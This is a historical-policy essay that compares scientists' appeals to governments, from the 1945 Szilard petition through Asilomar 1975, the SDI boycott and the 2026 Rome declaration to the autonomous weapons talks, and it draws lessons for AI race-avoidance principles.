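| Appeal | Request | Addressee | Channel | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report and Szilard petition, 1945 | No surprise use of the atomic bomb on Japan | US war leaders | Secret papers sent through official channels | Delay in using a new weapon in wartime |
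| Göttingen declaration, 1957 | West Germany to renounce nuclear weapons | The government and the public | Newspapers, then a meeting with the chancellor | A weaker position in NATO and against Soviet forces |
| Biologists' advice, 1960s | An end to US biological weapons | White House officials | Private papers, advisory panels and a petition | Low, since the weapons were unreliable |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | A pause, then safety rules | Researchers and their funders | A national academy and a conference | Almost none, since laboratories bore it |
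| Missile defence pledge, 1985–1986 | Researchers to refuse the money, Congress to withhold support | Researchers, the public and Congress | Campus petitions | The president's favourite defence project |

### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition, 1945

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-American physicist, conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In 1939 he drafted a letter for Einstein's signature that alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb, and Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a case study by Katja Grace, concludes that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of American bomb work, although the letter is famous as a case of scientists influencing a government.

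Szilard also persuaded colleagues to withhold many sensitive physics results, until Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons released in fission. According to MIRI, the paper's publication led several powers to start weapons programmes. Like principle 5, Szilard's secrecy was a voluntary norm among researchers, and a single refusal largely ended it.

By 1945 Szilard was working on the Manhattan Project in Chicago. Germany had surrendered, and he wanted to stop the United States from using the bomb on Japan. In June he and six colleagues, led by the physicist James Franck, proposed demonstrating it in an uninhabited place first. Much of their argument was about an arms race. They expected other countries to build bombs within a few years unless governments agreed on international control, and they thought a surprise attack would destroy the trust such an agreement needed.

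Four other physicists who advised the government's committee on atomic policy, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, rejected the proposal. "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use," they wrote, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). The government now had eminent scientists on both sides and could follow the advice that matched its plans.

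In July Szilard started a petition. He had originally wanted to oppose any use of the bomb, but after several drafts he asked only that the United States first publish detailed surrender terms and give Japan a chance to accept them. Between 65 and 150 people signed the various versions. The army stopped the petition at Oak Ridge, one of the project's main sites, because it implied that the project had a usable weapon. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of circulating it. Many employees could not have signed it because they did not know they were building a bomb.

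General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. It passed from Compton to an army officer and then to Groves, who did not forward it to Secretary of War Henry Stimson until August. An assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor President Truman saw it. After the war, Groves looked for evidence he could use to punish Szilard. Groves had once wanted to imprison Szilard as a security risk, but Physics Today reports that Stimson prevented it.

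Truman never considered the petition because the channel to him was blocked, but that probably does not explain why he used the bomb. On 26 July, he and his allies published surrender terms at Potsdam that did not mention the bomb or the emperor's future, and Japan did not accept them. If Truman had read the petition, he could have concluded that he had already met its condition. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, thought the military had decided long before. Verification was not an obstacle, since the scientists were asking one government to control its own weapon. The fourth explanation fits best, because a government at war saw a large and immediate gain from using the bomb, while the arms race that Franck's group predicted was years away.

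### What the Göttingen declaration changed

Unlike Szilard, West German physicists could speak publicly. On 5 April 1957 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer described tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefields, as little more than a development of artillery. A week later eighteen nuclear scientists, including Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, replied from Göttingen that a single tactical weapon could do as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb. They asked West Germany to renounce all nuclear weapons and said they would not help to make, test or use one.

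Adenauer first complained that the signatories of the Göttingen Manifesto were meddling in foreign policy, but on 17 April 1957 he received five of them at the chancellery. Afterwards the two sides announced that West Germany would not produce nuclear weapons, so the government had no reason to ask scientists to work on them.

Adenauer conceded nothing new. In October 1954 he had promised his allies that West Germany would not manufacture nuclear weapons on its territory. That promise was already legally binding, but it did not prevent the country from acquiring weapons made elsewhere. The scientists wanted West Germany to renounce possession as well, and Adenauer did not agree.

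Adenauer's later conduct suggests that the Göttingen declaration had not changed his mind. Within months his defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, was negotiating with France and Italy over joint work on nuclear weapons, until Charles de Gaulle ended the project in 1958. In March 1958 the West German parliament voted to equip the army with the most modern weapons. The army later acquired missiles and aircraft that could deliver American warheads, though the warheads stayed in American custody.

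The case for the declaration's influence rests on its slower effects, since it is hard to find a decision that the eighteen signatories reversed. It made nuclear weapons a public controversy and encouraged the mass campaign "Fight Atomic Death" in 1958. West Germany never built a bomb, and in 1969 it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also ruled out possessing one. But a different chancellor signed the treaty, 12 years after the declaration, under American pressure and while seeking better relations with Moscow. The signatories probably made a German bomb politically harder, since a government that wanted one would have needed physicists to build it.

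The Göttingen declaration also fits poorly with the salience explanation, because voters can care about an issue and still choose a government for other reasons. Polls found that most West Germans opposed nuclear weapons for their army, yet Adenauer's party won an absolute majority in September 1957, five months after the declaration.

### How biologists argued against biological weapons

American biologists had more success opposing a weapon that their government valued less. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, spent the summer of 1963 advising the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He later recalled visiting the army's biological weapons centre at Fort Detrick, where an officer told him that germ weapons were attractive because they cost much less than nuclear ones.

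Meselson thought the United States should avoid biological weapons. It already had nuclear weapons, so biological ones added little to its power to deter an attack. But poorer countries could copy them and gain a cheap way to threaten American cities, so by developing them the United States was doing those countries' research. In the earlier model of cheating, a state always gains in the short run by racing. Meselson argued instead that the United States was safer without biological weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own, so it could renounce them without a Soviet promise or inspectors.

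In February 1967 Meselson and other scientists delivered a petition with about 5,000 signatures to the White House, asking for a review of policy on chemical and biological weapons. President Johnson did not change the policy. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and members of Congress began asking questions.

When Richard Nixon became president in 1969, he appointed Henry Kissinger, whom Meselson knew from Harvard, as national security adviser. Meselson sent Kissinger papers setting out the case against biological weapons. Nixon's defence secretary asked for a review, and a panel of the president's science advisers recommended giving the weapons up, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using them. On 25 November Nixon renounced biological warfare, ordered the destruction of the stockpile and limited the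 programme to defence.

Nixon had taken the third step of uptake, adoption, without waiting for any other country. The scientists' arguments were not the only reason. Biological weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, and the sheep deaths had embarrassed the army. Nixon was also facing criticism for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and giving up biological weapons could improve his reputation while he continued to use both. Realists can therefore argue that he gave up very little. But the United States had kept a germ weapons programme since the Second World War, and its top officers still wanted one. Meselson and the advisers gave civilian officials a reason to think the programme made the country less safe. Similarly, in Adler's account of missile defence, experts changed officials' view of the national interest.

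The fourth step came with the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, building a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat from about 1973. Participants later said the molecular biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov had helped persuade Soviet leaders that genetics could produce better weapons. Close access to leaders helped scientists argue for weapons as well as against them. Ovchinnikov soon became a vice-president of the Soviet Academy, the same rank as Millionshchikov, who had come to accept limits on missile defence.

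Without inspections, outsiders struggled to detect the breach. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and in the 1980s Meselson himself found their account plausible. He took a team to the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and showed that most of the victims had been downwind of the plant. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Even Nixon's order was not fully carried out. In 1975 senators learned that a CIA official had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin that should have been destroyed.

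The third explanation is therefore partly right about biological weapons. Governments made the promise despite the lack of verification, but that lack made the promise much easier to break.

### Recombinant DNA and the guidelines of 1976

The best-known success of scientists' self-restraint began with an objection to one experiment. In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had joined DNA from a tumour-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, and planned to put the result into living bacteria. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected that the bacteria might be dangerous, and Berg stopped after consulting colleagues. A year later Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. The scientists who heard him voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks.

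The Academy set up a committee under Berg, which in July 1974 called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that scientists universally observed it, though some disagreed with it and nobody could enforce it. In February 1975 researchers from around the world met at Asilomar to decide what should follow. They agreed to end the moratorium and recommended stricter precautions for riskier experiments, but the most dangerous ones would have to wait.

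The organisers had planned to publish the recommendations as their own statement, without a vote, because they didn't expect agreement. Participants insisted on voting and supported the text overwhelmingly, over the objections of three scientists who had won or would win Nobel prizes. The organisers then edited it further, which annoyed some participants. This method was less democratic than the 90% rule at Asilomar in 2017, but it let the text include details that a minority disliked. On the last evening, the law professor Roger Dworkin had explained how courts might hold scientists liable for an accident, which frightened his listeners and made them much readier to produce rules the next day.

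In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, turned the recommendations into guidelines. Researchers had to follow them to receive NIH money, which Grace thought was plausibly important because the agency funded most work in the field. The NIH enforced this condition in 1981, when it penalised Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles who had given two patients recombinant DNA without his university's approval. Cline lost research grants. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, which Grace attributed to social pressure, strong incentives and bigger safety budgets.

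Unlike principle 5, the appeal therefore had a specified standard and a penalty, along with local committees to review the work. The NIH also applied the guidelines to its own laboratories, so the government accepted a rule for its own conduct, but it gave up almost nothing by doing so. The scientists wanted the guidelines too, because many feared that Congress would otherwise write stricter rules. The guidelines were easier to relax than a statute, and the NIH loosened them as evidence of safety accumulated.

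### Whether Asilomar worked because it was narrow

The organisers of the 1975 conference deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore told Grace that this omission was a large part of why the conference succeeded. Scientists later tried a similar process for stem cells, and it failed because the main disagreements were moral rather than scientific.

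The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, criticized the participants for assessing only the experiments they themselves wanted to do and ignoring commercial uses and deliberate misuse. One working group did warn about military applications and recommend an international ban. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the conference, while Soviet biologists were starting to apply the new genetics to weapons, which rules about protective equipment in American universities could not prevent.

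The approach had limits even for peaceful research. Marken argues in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the 1975 meeting led people to equate safety with physically containing engineered organisms. That idea of safety is little help with crops and other organisms intended for release.

It is also unclear whether the guidelines would have prevented a catastrophe, because the dangers that worried the participants turned out to be almost nonexistent. To show why this matters, Grace imagined a dangerous organism that escapes about once a month and precautions that halve the rate. The precautions halve the harm if the organism causes stomach aches, but they only delay the end by about a month if it destroys civilisation. The same reasoning applies to an AI safety standard that lowers the yearly risk of a disaster but lets the race continue.

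Other conditions in 1975 were unusually favourable. The field was small, and the astronomer Martin Rees suspected that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make a similar agreement harder now. The risks were immediate, whereas AI researchers in 2017 were asking people to prepare for systems that might be decades away. Even so, several biologists noticed that people thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Pollack admitted that he would probably have rationalised away his worries if his own research had been at stake. Principle 5 relies on each AI team to recognise when it is cutting corners, so it is open to the same bias.

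The objection that Asilomar succeeded by staying narrow seems right, at least about racing. A government can make safety a condition of its grants, and a narrow rule is a good start when one funder dominates a field. But no single funder pays for AI research in both the United States and China.

### The pledge to refuse missile defence money

The prospect of losing research funding helped persuade scientists to comply at Asilomar, but ten years later scientists tried to use research funding as leverage against the government that supplied it.

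In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. Critics nicknamed it Star Wars. By 1985 its managers were recruiting university researchers, and about 3,000 had asked about contracts. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with petitions, later merged into one. The signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to an excerpt published by the American Physical Society. They argued that its managers wanted the prestige of well-known universities to win support in Congress, so refusing would deprive the programme of a political asset as well as of research.

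The pledge spread quickly. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* (1986). That October the organisers counted nearly 60% of the combined faculties of 20 leading physics departments, according to a newspaper report quoted with the UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985). One professor in *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*, a press report from October 1985, expected refusing SDI money would probably hurt individual researchers, because other funding was getting scarcer.

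The signatories had less power over the programme than one might infer from these numbers. An SDI official, Simon Worden, pointed out that very little of the work was basic research and that only a small share of engineers had signed. As a hypothetical example, if universities were going to do 5% of the work and 60% of their researchers refused, the programme would lose at most 3% of its work, and less if the others took the extra contracts. Staff at government and industrial laboratories often had no say over who funded them, so they could not easily join the boycott and wrote to Congress instead. Some opponents at Cornell wanted to ban SDI research from campus but gave up the idea. A university vice-president told Physics Today he thought they feared the precedent of judging research by political criteria.

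The government could also retaliate. Donald Hicks, a senior defence official, told senators that he was not keen to see Pentagon money go to outspoken opponents of its aims, even for basic research.

Physicists' opinions were more mixed than the pledge implied. In a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society, commissioned by a group opposed to SDI, 62% were against deploying the system and 23% were in favour. But respondents supported basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. The public was more hopeful. In a January 1985 poll, 62% of Americans said a Star Wars system could work. In the 1960s, residents who didn't want nuclear interceptors near their homes had helped scientists defeat a missile defence system. In the 1980s, the public mostly heard a promise of protection, and the scientists had no comparable ally.

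Scribner reported in *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* that SDI received $3.5 billion for fiscal 1987, 27% less than the $4.8 billion the administration had requested. He linked Congress's resistance to sobering studies by respected experts and to anger at the administration for reinterpreting the ABM Treaty. The boycott pledge may have added to these doubts, but its effect is hard to isolate. *Discursive Choices*, a historical study of the boycott, treats it partly as a challenge to the military's role in academic research, an aim it could pursue without stopping SDI.

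The programme survived. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Democrats who had long criticised it helped to pass a large new investment that year. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, put total spending at over $30 billion by fiscal 1993. In May 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, the defence secretary, Les Aspin, announced the end of the Star Wars era, renamed the agency and made defence against shorter-range missiles its priority. The Heritage Foundation's *Aspin's "Star Wars" Deception*, written by supporters of missile defence, argued that very little had changed, because all the main projects kept some funding. In 2025 President Trump ordered a new national missile shield with interceptors in space.

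### The Rome declaration, July 2026

A recent appeal revives the form of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and asks governments for much more than the 2017 principles did. From 14 to 16 July 2026, more than 200 people met at the papal villas in Castel Gandolfo, near Rome, to discuss AI and nuclear war. They included Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Mia Clarke (2026) in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Pugwash helped organise the meeting, and its *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) records a shared view that neither the industry nor any one country could deal with the problem alone.

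The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly adopted a declaration of six principles, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). It warned of an AI race as dangerous as the nuclear one and asked governments, companies and international organisations to enable a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" through shared mechanisms such as verification. It said "no government should permit" fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, unless there are means to monitor and halt it. It also called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons.

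These requests remedy several faults of principle 5 by naming governments, asking for a slowdown, and treating verification as part of the task. Some of the wording is still loose enough that a defence ministry could sign a ban on reckless integration and claim that its own was careful. The request about self-improvement is firmer, because a laboratory either can stop the process or cannot, though proving this to a rival would be difficult.

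ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* describes working groups in which political, scientific and religious leaders deliberated over the drafting of the text, and IPS (2026) lists former heads of state and government among those who adopted it. Former leaders can often get meetings with current ones, but they cannot commit a country to anything. The Holy See, which hosted, can sign treaties and has joined the one that bans nuclear weapons, but it has no arsenal or AI industry to restrain, so it gives up little by offering its support.

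By early December 2026, no government appeared to have publicly accepted the declaration or changed its conduct because of it. According to Clarke, Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, wrote in July that the declaration's practical value would depend on governments turning its principles into rules. After less than five months, it is too early to call the declaration a failure, since Meselson's advice took six years to become policy.

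If states do act, the declaration's influence will be easier to see on some subjects than on others. Governments were discussing AI in nuclear command before the Rome meeting, and the UN General Assembly had adopted a resolution on it, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the previous December. A new treaty on the subject would therefore be weak evidence that the laureates had persuaded anyone. A government limit on automated AI research would be more of a departure, but the laureates would share the credit with the AI company employees who published *Pacing the Frontier* later that month.

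## Autonomous weapons: many of the same researchers, a different result

The campaign against autonomous weapons is the closest comparison for the race-avoidance norms. The Future of Life Institute helped organise the researchers' appeals on both subjects within the same four years, and Elon Musk, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis backed both. No government opened talks on race avoidance in that period, but governments were already discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, and a majority now favour a treaty.

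### A forum that was already open

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members restrict or ban particular weapons through separate protocols. Members decide by consensus, so a single state can block any decision. If each of the 128 current members independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time.

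Academics were warning about military uses of AI by the mid-2000s, according to the political scientists Rosert and Sauer in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020). The subject gained political weight only after Human Rights Watch, which had campaigned against landmines, took it up in 2012. In April 2013 a coalition of nongovernmental organisations (NGOs) launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. That November, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed by consensus to a French proposal for talks (Stop Killer Robots, *The Convention on Conventional Weapons and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2013). The members had achieved nothing substantive since 2011, so the new subject had little competition on their agenda.

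Governments had already met twice to discuss autonomous weapons when the Future of Life Institute published its first letter on them in July 2015.

### The three appeals

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) warned that if one major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, an arms race would be almost inevitable. Because these weapons need no rare materials, the signatories expected them to become cheap and reach terrorists and dictators. They also worried that AI weapons would turn the public against their field. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Toby Walsh said the researchers released the letter to "help move the UN talks along" (Communications of the ACM, 2015).

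This request left "offensive" and "meaningful" undefined, but it asked for a ban, which states can negotiate and sign. Asilomar principle 18, which many of the same people supported 18 months later, stated only that a race "should be avoided".

The second letter, in August 2017, came from 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 26 countries. The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) addressed the states in the talks. In it, the founders congratulated the Indian ambassador chairing the talks, offered technical advice, and complained that the next meeting had been cancelled because a few states had not paid their UN contributions. Two of the founders were from China and three were from Russia, countries almost absent from the Asilomar programme that January.

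The founders did not use the word "ban" in their letter, although the press release did (Fortune, 2017). They asked governments to prevent an arms race and "find a way to protect us all", which a government could have agreed to while still opposing a ban.

In July 2018, three months after the KAIST boycott, more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals called on governments to pass laws against lethal autonomous weapons. They pledged that, in the absence of such laws, they would neither take part in nor support the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons (Fortune (2018) quotes the text). Google DeepMind signed as an organisation (Conn (2018), *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). DeepMind's parent company dropped a similar commitment in 2025.

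### Stuart Russell's dealings with diplomats

Russell joined the campaign in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed him to ask for support. He suggested starting with a rule for computer scientists, something like "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans." He thought any normal person would agree. He described what followed in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2022.

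Stuart Russell was invited to Geneva in 2015 to speak as an expert at a meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). He explained autonomy by comparing a weapon to a chess program, whose developers write the code but don't choose the moves. He told the diplomats that all the components already existed. Campaigners had been saying that such weapons were 20 to 30 years away, while his robotics colleagues said "18 months, tops".

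Russell doubted that moral arguments would sway governments that distrusted one another's morality, so he appealed to their self-interest. A small quadcopter carrying three grams of explosive could kill a person at close range. A shipping container might hold a million such quadcopters, and an attacker could launch them all at once because none needs an operator. Autonomous weapons would then be cheap weapons of mass destruction, which he expected to worry every government present.

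The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the talk, but the Americans and British did not. Russell suspected that the US and Britain wanted to keep their military lead over enemies who might develop AI weapons. His suspicion fits what the US Defense Department was saying at the time.

The argument closely resembles the one Matthew Meselson made about biological weapons, and Russell hoped the two governments would eventually see that they had accepted it before. But the comparison works only for small, cheap weapons. Autonomy may also improve submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, which poor countries and terrorists can't easily copy. A government with the best aircraft could accept Russell's whole argument about quadcopters and still refuse a general ban.

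In late 2019 a small group of supporters and opponents of a ban met at Max Tegmark's house in Boston and discussed a compromise in which states would set a minimum size and explosive payload, prohibiting swarms of small weapons but allowing large ones. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had set a precedent by banning exploding projectiles below 400 grams. Russell thought the compromise was better than nothing, but feared that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill.

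He also tried to reach the public with *Slaughterbots*, a short film he made with funding from the Future of Life Institute. It premiered at the CCW in November 2017 and drew millions of viewers. At the same meeting, the Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. The campaigners had been using a similar estimate themselves. Three years later, according to a UN report, Turkish-made Kargu drones autonomously hunted retreating fighters in Libya.

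### What the talks produced

The UN disarmament office's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* lists three informal meetings from 2014 to 2016. In December 2016 the CCW's members made the talks formal by creating a Group of Governmental Experts. Article 36, a British campaign group, was hopeful in *States to start formal talks on killer robots in 2017* (2016) because earlier expert groups had led to binding protocols.

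The number of states calling for a ban on autonomous weapons rose from 14 in 2016 to 26 in April 2018 (Sauer 2016, *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*; Conn). The 26 included China, but observers understood it to support a ban only on using the weapons, which would have left it free to develop them.

The expert group agreed ten guiding principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019, and all the CCW's members adopted all eleven that November. The members affirmed, among other things, that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The United States, Russia and China thus all reached the second step of uptake, endorsement, but the principles mostly restated existing duties, so none of the three had to cancel a weapon. In 2021 the group met for 20 days but could not agree on a substantive report.

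Supporters of new rules then turned to the UN General Assembly, where one state can't block a resolution. In December 2023 the Assembly voted 152 to 4 to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons, and a year later it voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations in New York. Russia opposed both resolutions and the United States supported both. In November 2025, under President Trump, the United States joined Russia in voting against a similar text in the Assembly's disarmament committee. Resolutions of this kind are not binding, so these votes are endorsements too.

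### The American and Russian positions

In November 2012, before any of the letters, a Pentagon directive required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This was the third step, a rule for the government's own conduct, but it was weak because, as Sauer pointed out, officials might sometimes consider no human judgment appropriate.

Officials also said openly that the policy might depend on what rivals did. In March 2016 Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, said the United States would not let machines decide to kill, except in cases such as cyber defence, where people are too slow. He added that the country might face a competitor more willing to hand over that authority, and would then have to decide how to compete. Work said this ten months before the Asilomar conference, so it is good evidence for the fourth explanation. He already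 understood the case for restraint and thought competition might override it.

In Geneva, American and British delegates argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians by finding targets more accurately. Russell replied that this assumes armies would use them much as they use drones. If the weapons were cheaper, more armies would use them in more places, and total civilian deaths could rise even if each attack were more precise. In 2021 the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct. Russia questioned whether the subject was ready for discussion.

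The US and Russia used similar methods in 2026. In September their diplomats forced negotiators to remove safeguards from a UN draft on autonomous weapons, including human review of targets chosen by AI, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026), a summary of a Washington Post investigation. Tan's summary for China's Xinhua news agency, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that the removed safeguards included requirements for the weapons to be predictable and reliable. Each government brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting on the last day, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

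Several of the deleted safeguards resembled rules in the Pentagon's directive, which the Biden administration had revised in 2023. In June 2026 Trump had ordered an update within 90 days, but by late September the government had not published one. American officials may have wanted to avoid endorsing rules they were about to drop, or they may have objected to other countries holding the United States to its own policy.

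The CCW's members met again in November to decide their next step. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States and Russia were reluctant to accept binding rules, and their diplomats worked to weaken the text.

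Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed through the final night. By Friday the proposed protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to define. After several more changes, the text at two in the morning was a promise to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected, and its chief delegate reportedly had no instructions that allowed any negotiations. By half past three, "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

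Løvold favours a treaty and called the outcome a setback. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoni, was more positive, telling AFP that states had agreed on 21 November to develop an international instrument over the next two years, covering which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it only regulates (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The decision left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

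A day earlier, the American government had announced its understanding with China on human involvement in military decisions, but it was much less willing to let 128 states turn that idea into law.

### The comparison with blinding lasers and landmines

Rosert and Sauer asked why the campaign had made so little legal progress by 2020, when 30 states supported it. They compared it with the successful campaigns against lasers designed to blind people and against anti-personnel landmines. They sorted the reasons for success into three groups: features of the issue and how campaigners describe it, the people and states involved, and the institution where states negotiate.

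| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue: the harm | Permanent blindness, which people can easily imagine | Lost limbs, with photographs and data from field hospitals | No characteristic injury |
| Issue: the legal objection | Unnecessary suffering for soldiers | Mines can't tell civilians from soldiers | Machines may confuse civilians with soldiers, but software improves |
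| Actors | The Red Cross, Sweden and France; the United States changed sides | Over 1,000 groups, with Canada leading | 160 groups, but no leading state by 2020 |
| Institution | The CCW, by consensus | Outside the CCW, with a two-thirds vote if needed | The CCW, by consensus |
| Result | Banned in 1995 | Banned in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China | No ban by December 2026 |

The laser ban came before any army had used the weapons in battle, so campaigners against autonomous weapons saw it as a model. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum, recommended it to CCW delegates. One argument in the laser talks had been that advanced countries would keep their lead for at most 20 or 30 years before everyone had the weapon. According to Human Rights Watch, this helped convince militaries that they would be better off if nobody had it.

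Rosert and Sauer thought the campaign had copied its predecessors too closely. Blinding lasers and landmines are kinds of weapon, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and operators can switch on or off depending on the task. A ban could therefore cover one of two identical drones and not the other. The campaigners' main argument, that the weapons could not distinguish civilians from soldiers, had worked against landmines but would fail if engineers solved that problem. The phrase "killer robots" attracted the press but made the danger seem futuristic.

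They recommended three changes. Campaigners should argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They should ask states to require human control over weapons rather than ban a category of them, a change the campaign had already begun to make in 2019. They should also press the CCW to vote, since its consensus rule is a tradition that the treaty does not strictly require.

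Sauer belonged to a group of academics within the campaign, so this was friendly criticism. The criticism rests on only three cases, and Rosert and Sauer acknowledged that their method could not show which factors mattered most. They wanted a stronger moral argument, but Russell thought morality would not persuade the governments that mattered. Both could be right, because an appeal to dignity may win over voters and smaller states without changing the Pentagon's plans.

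Later events suggest that better strategy would not have been enough. Austria led the General Assembly resolutions, support grew, and the talks moved from defining a category of weapons to describing human control. The United States and Russia then reportedly removed a rule on human control from the September draft. A treaty adopted by vote would have avoided their vetoes, but it would not have bound them without their consent.

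Such a treaty might still do some good. Rosert and Sauer describe the landmine ban as influencing even countries that never joined, because it stigmatized the weapon. But in 2025 five European members that border Russia moved to leave it. They had promised to give up landmines at a time when they felt safe, and they changed their minds after that sense of safety was gone, as realists would expect.

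Crootof (2015) explained the difference more simply in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. She and another legal scholar had identified a dozen conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, such as the weapon being ineffective, armies having an alternative, and others being able to identify violations. She found that only one, the engagement of campaigners, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. States gave up very little by banning blinding lasers, because they could still use lasers for aiming, and American troops in Iraq had devices that dazzled people temporarily. No comparable substitute exists for a weapon that reacts faster than any person can.

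### What the letters added

France proposed the talks 20 months before the researchers' first letter, so the researchers did not start them. Belfield credited the AI community with key roles in getting NGOs to take up the issue and in establishing the UN process, but he counted NGO workers and campaigners as part of that community. According to Rosert and Sauer, governments agreed almost unanimously that civil society, as represented by the campaign, had put the subject on the UN's agenda.

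The letters may have helped make the talks formal in 2016. When Human Rights Watch told delegates that the weapons would spread, it quoted the 2015 letter as evidence, and computer scientists could make that prediction with more authority than lawyers. But the campaign was already asking for a formal group, and so was Crootof, who thought a ban unlikely to work. Governments might well have created the group without the letters.

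It is therefore safer to credit the whole campaign, of which the researchers were one part. With a forum and a specific request, it obtained 12 years of talks, a set of agreed principles and majority support for a treaty, but no binding limit on any major military power. Much of its support came from states that have little of the technology and so lose less from a ban. This pattern fits the fourth explanation, though not perfectly, because if autonomous weapons become as cheap as Russell expected, a small country that gives them up also loses a way to threaten a large one.

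The talks also weaken the idea that governments won't promise anything without verification. Sauer warned in 2016 that full autonomy might depend only on a software switch, which an inspector could hardly check. Most governments were still willing to negotiate binding rules.

### Differences between a weapon and a race

The autonomous weapons campaign had advantages besides a forum and a clearer request that could explain the different result. It was led by experienced NGOs, whose staff had worked on landmines and knew the diplomats. No such organisation campaigned for race avoidance between 2015 and 2018. Officials were also already interested in autonomous weapons, as the Pentagon's 2012 directive shows, so the researchers joined a discussion that governments wanted to have.

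Opponents of autonomous weapons could also appeal to existing law. States had long accepted that armies must distinguish civilians from soldiers and must not cause unnecessary suffering. Human Rights Watch could also cite the Martens Clause of 1899, under which the principles of humanity and public conscience still protect people in war where no specific rule exists. A delegate who objected to a new weapon could therefore claim to be applying rules that every government in the room had accepted. Those rules cover how states fight, not how carefully a company or ministry must test a new AI system in peacetime, so an official arguing for principle 5 would have had to propose a new duty.

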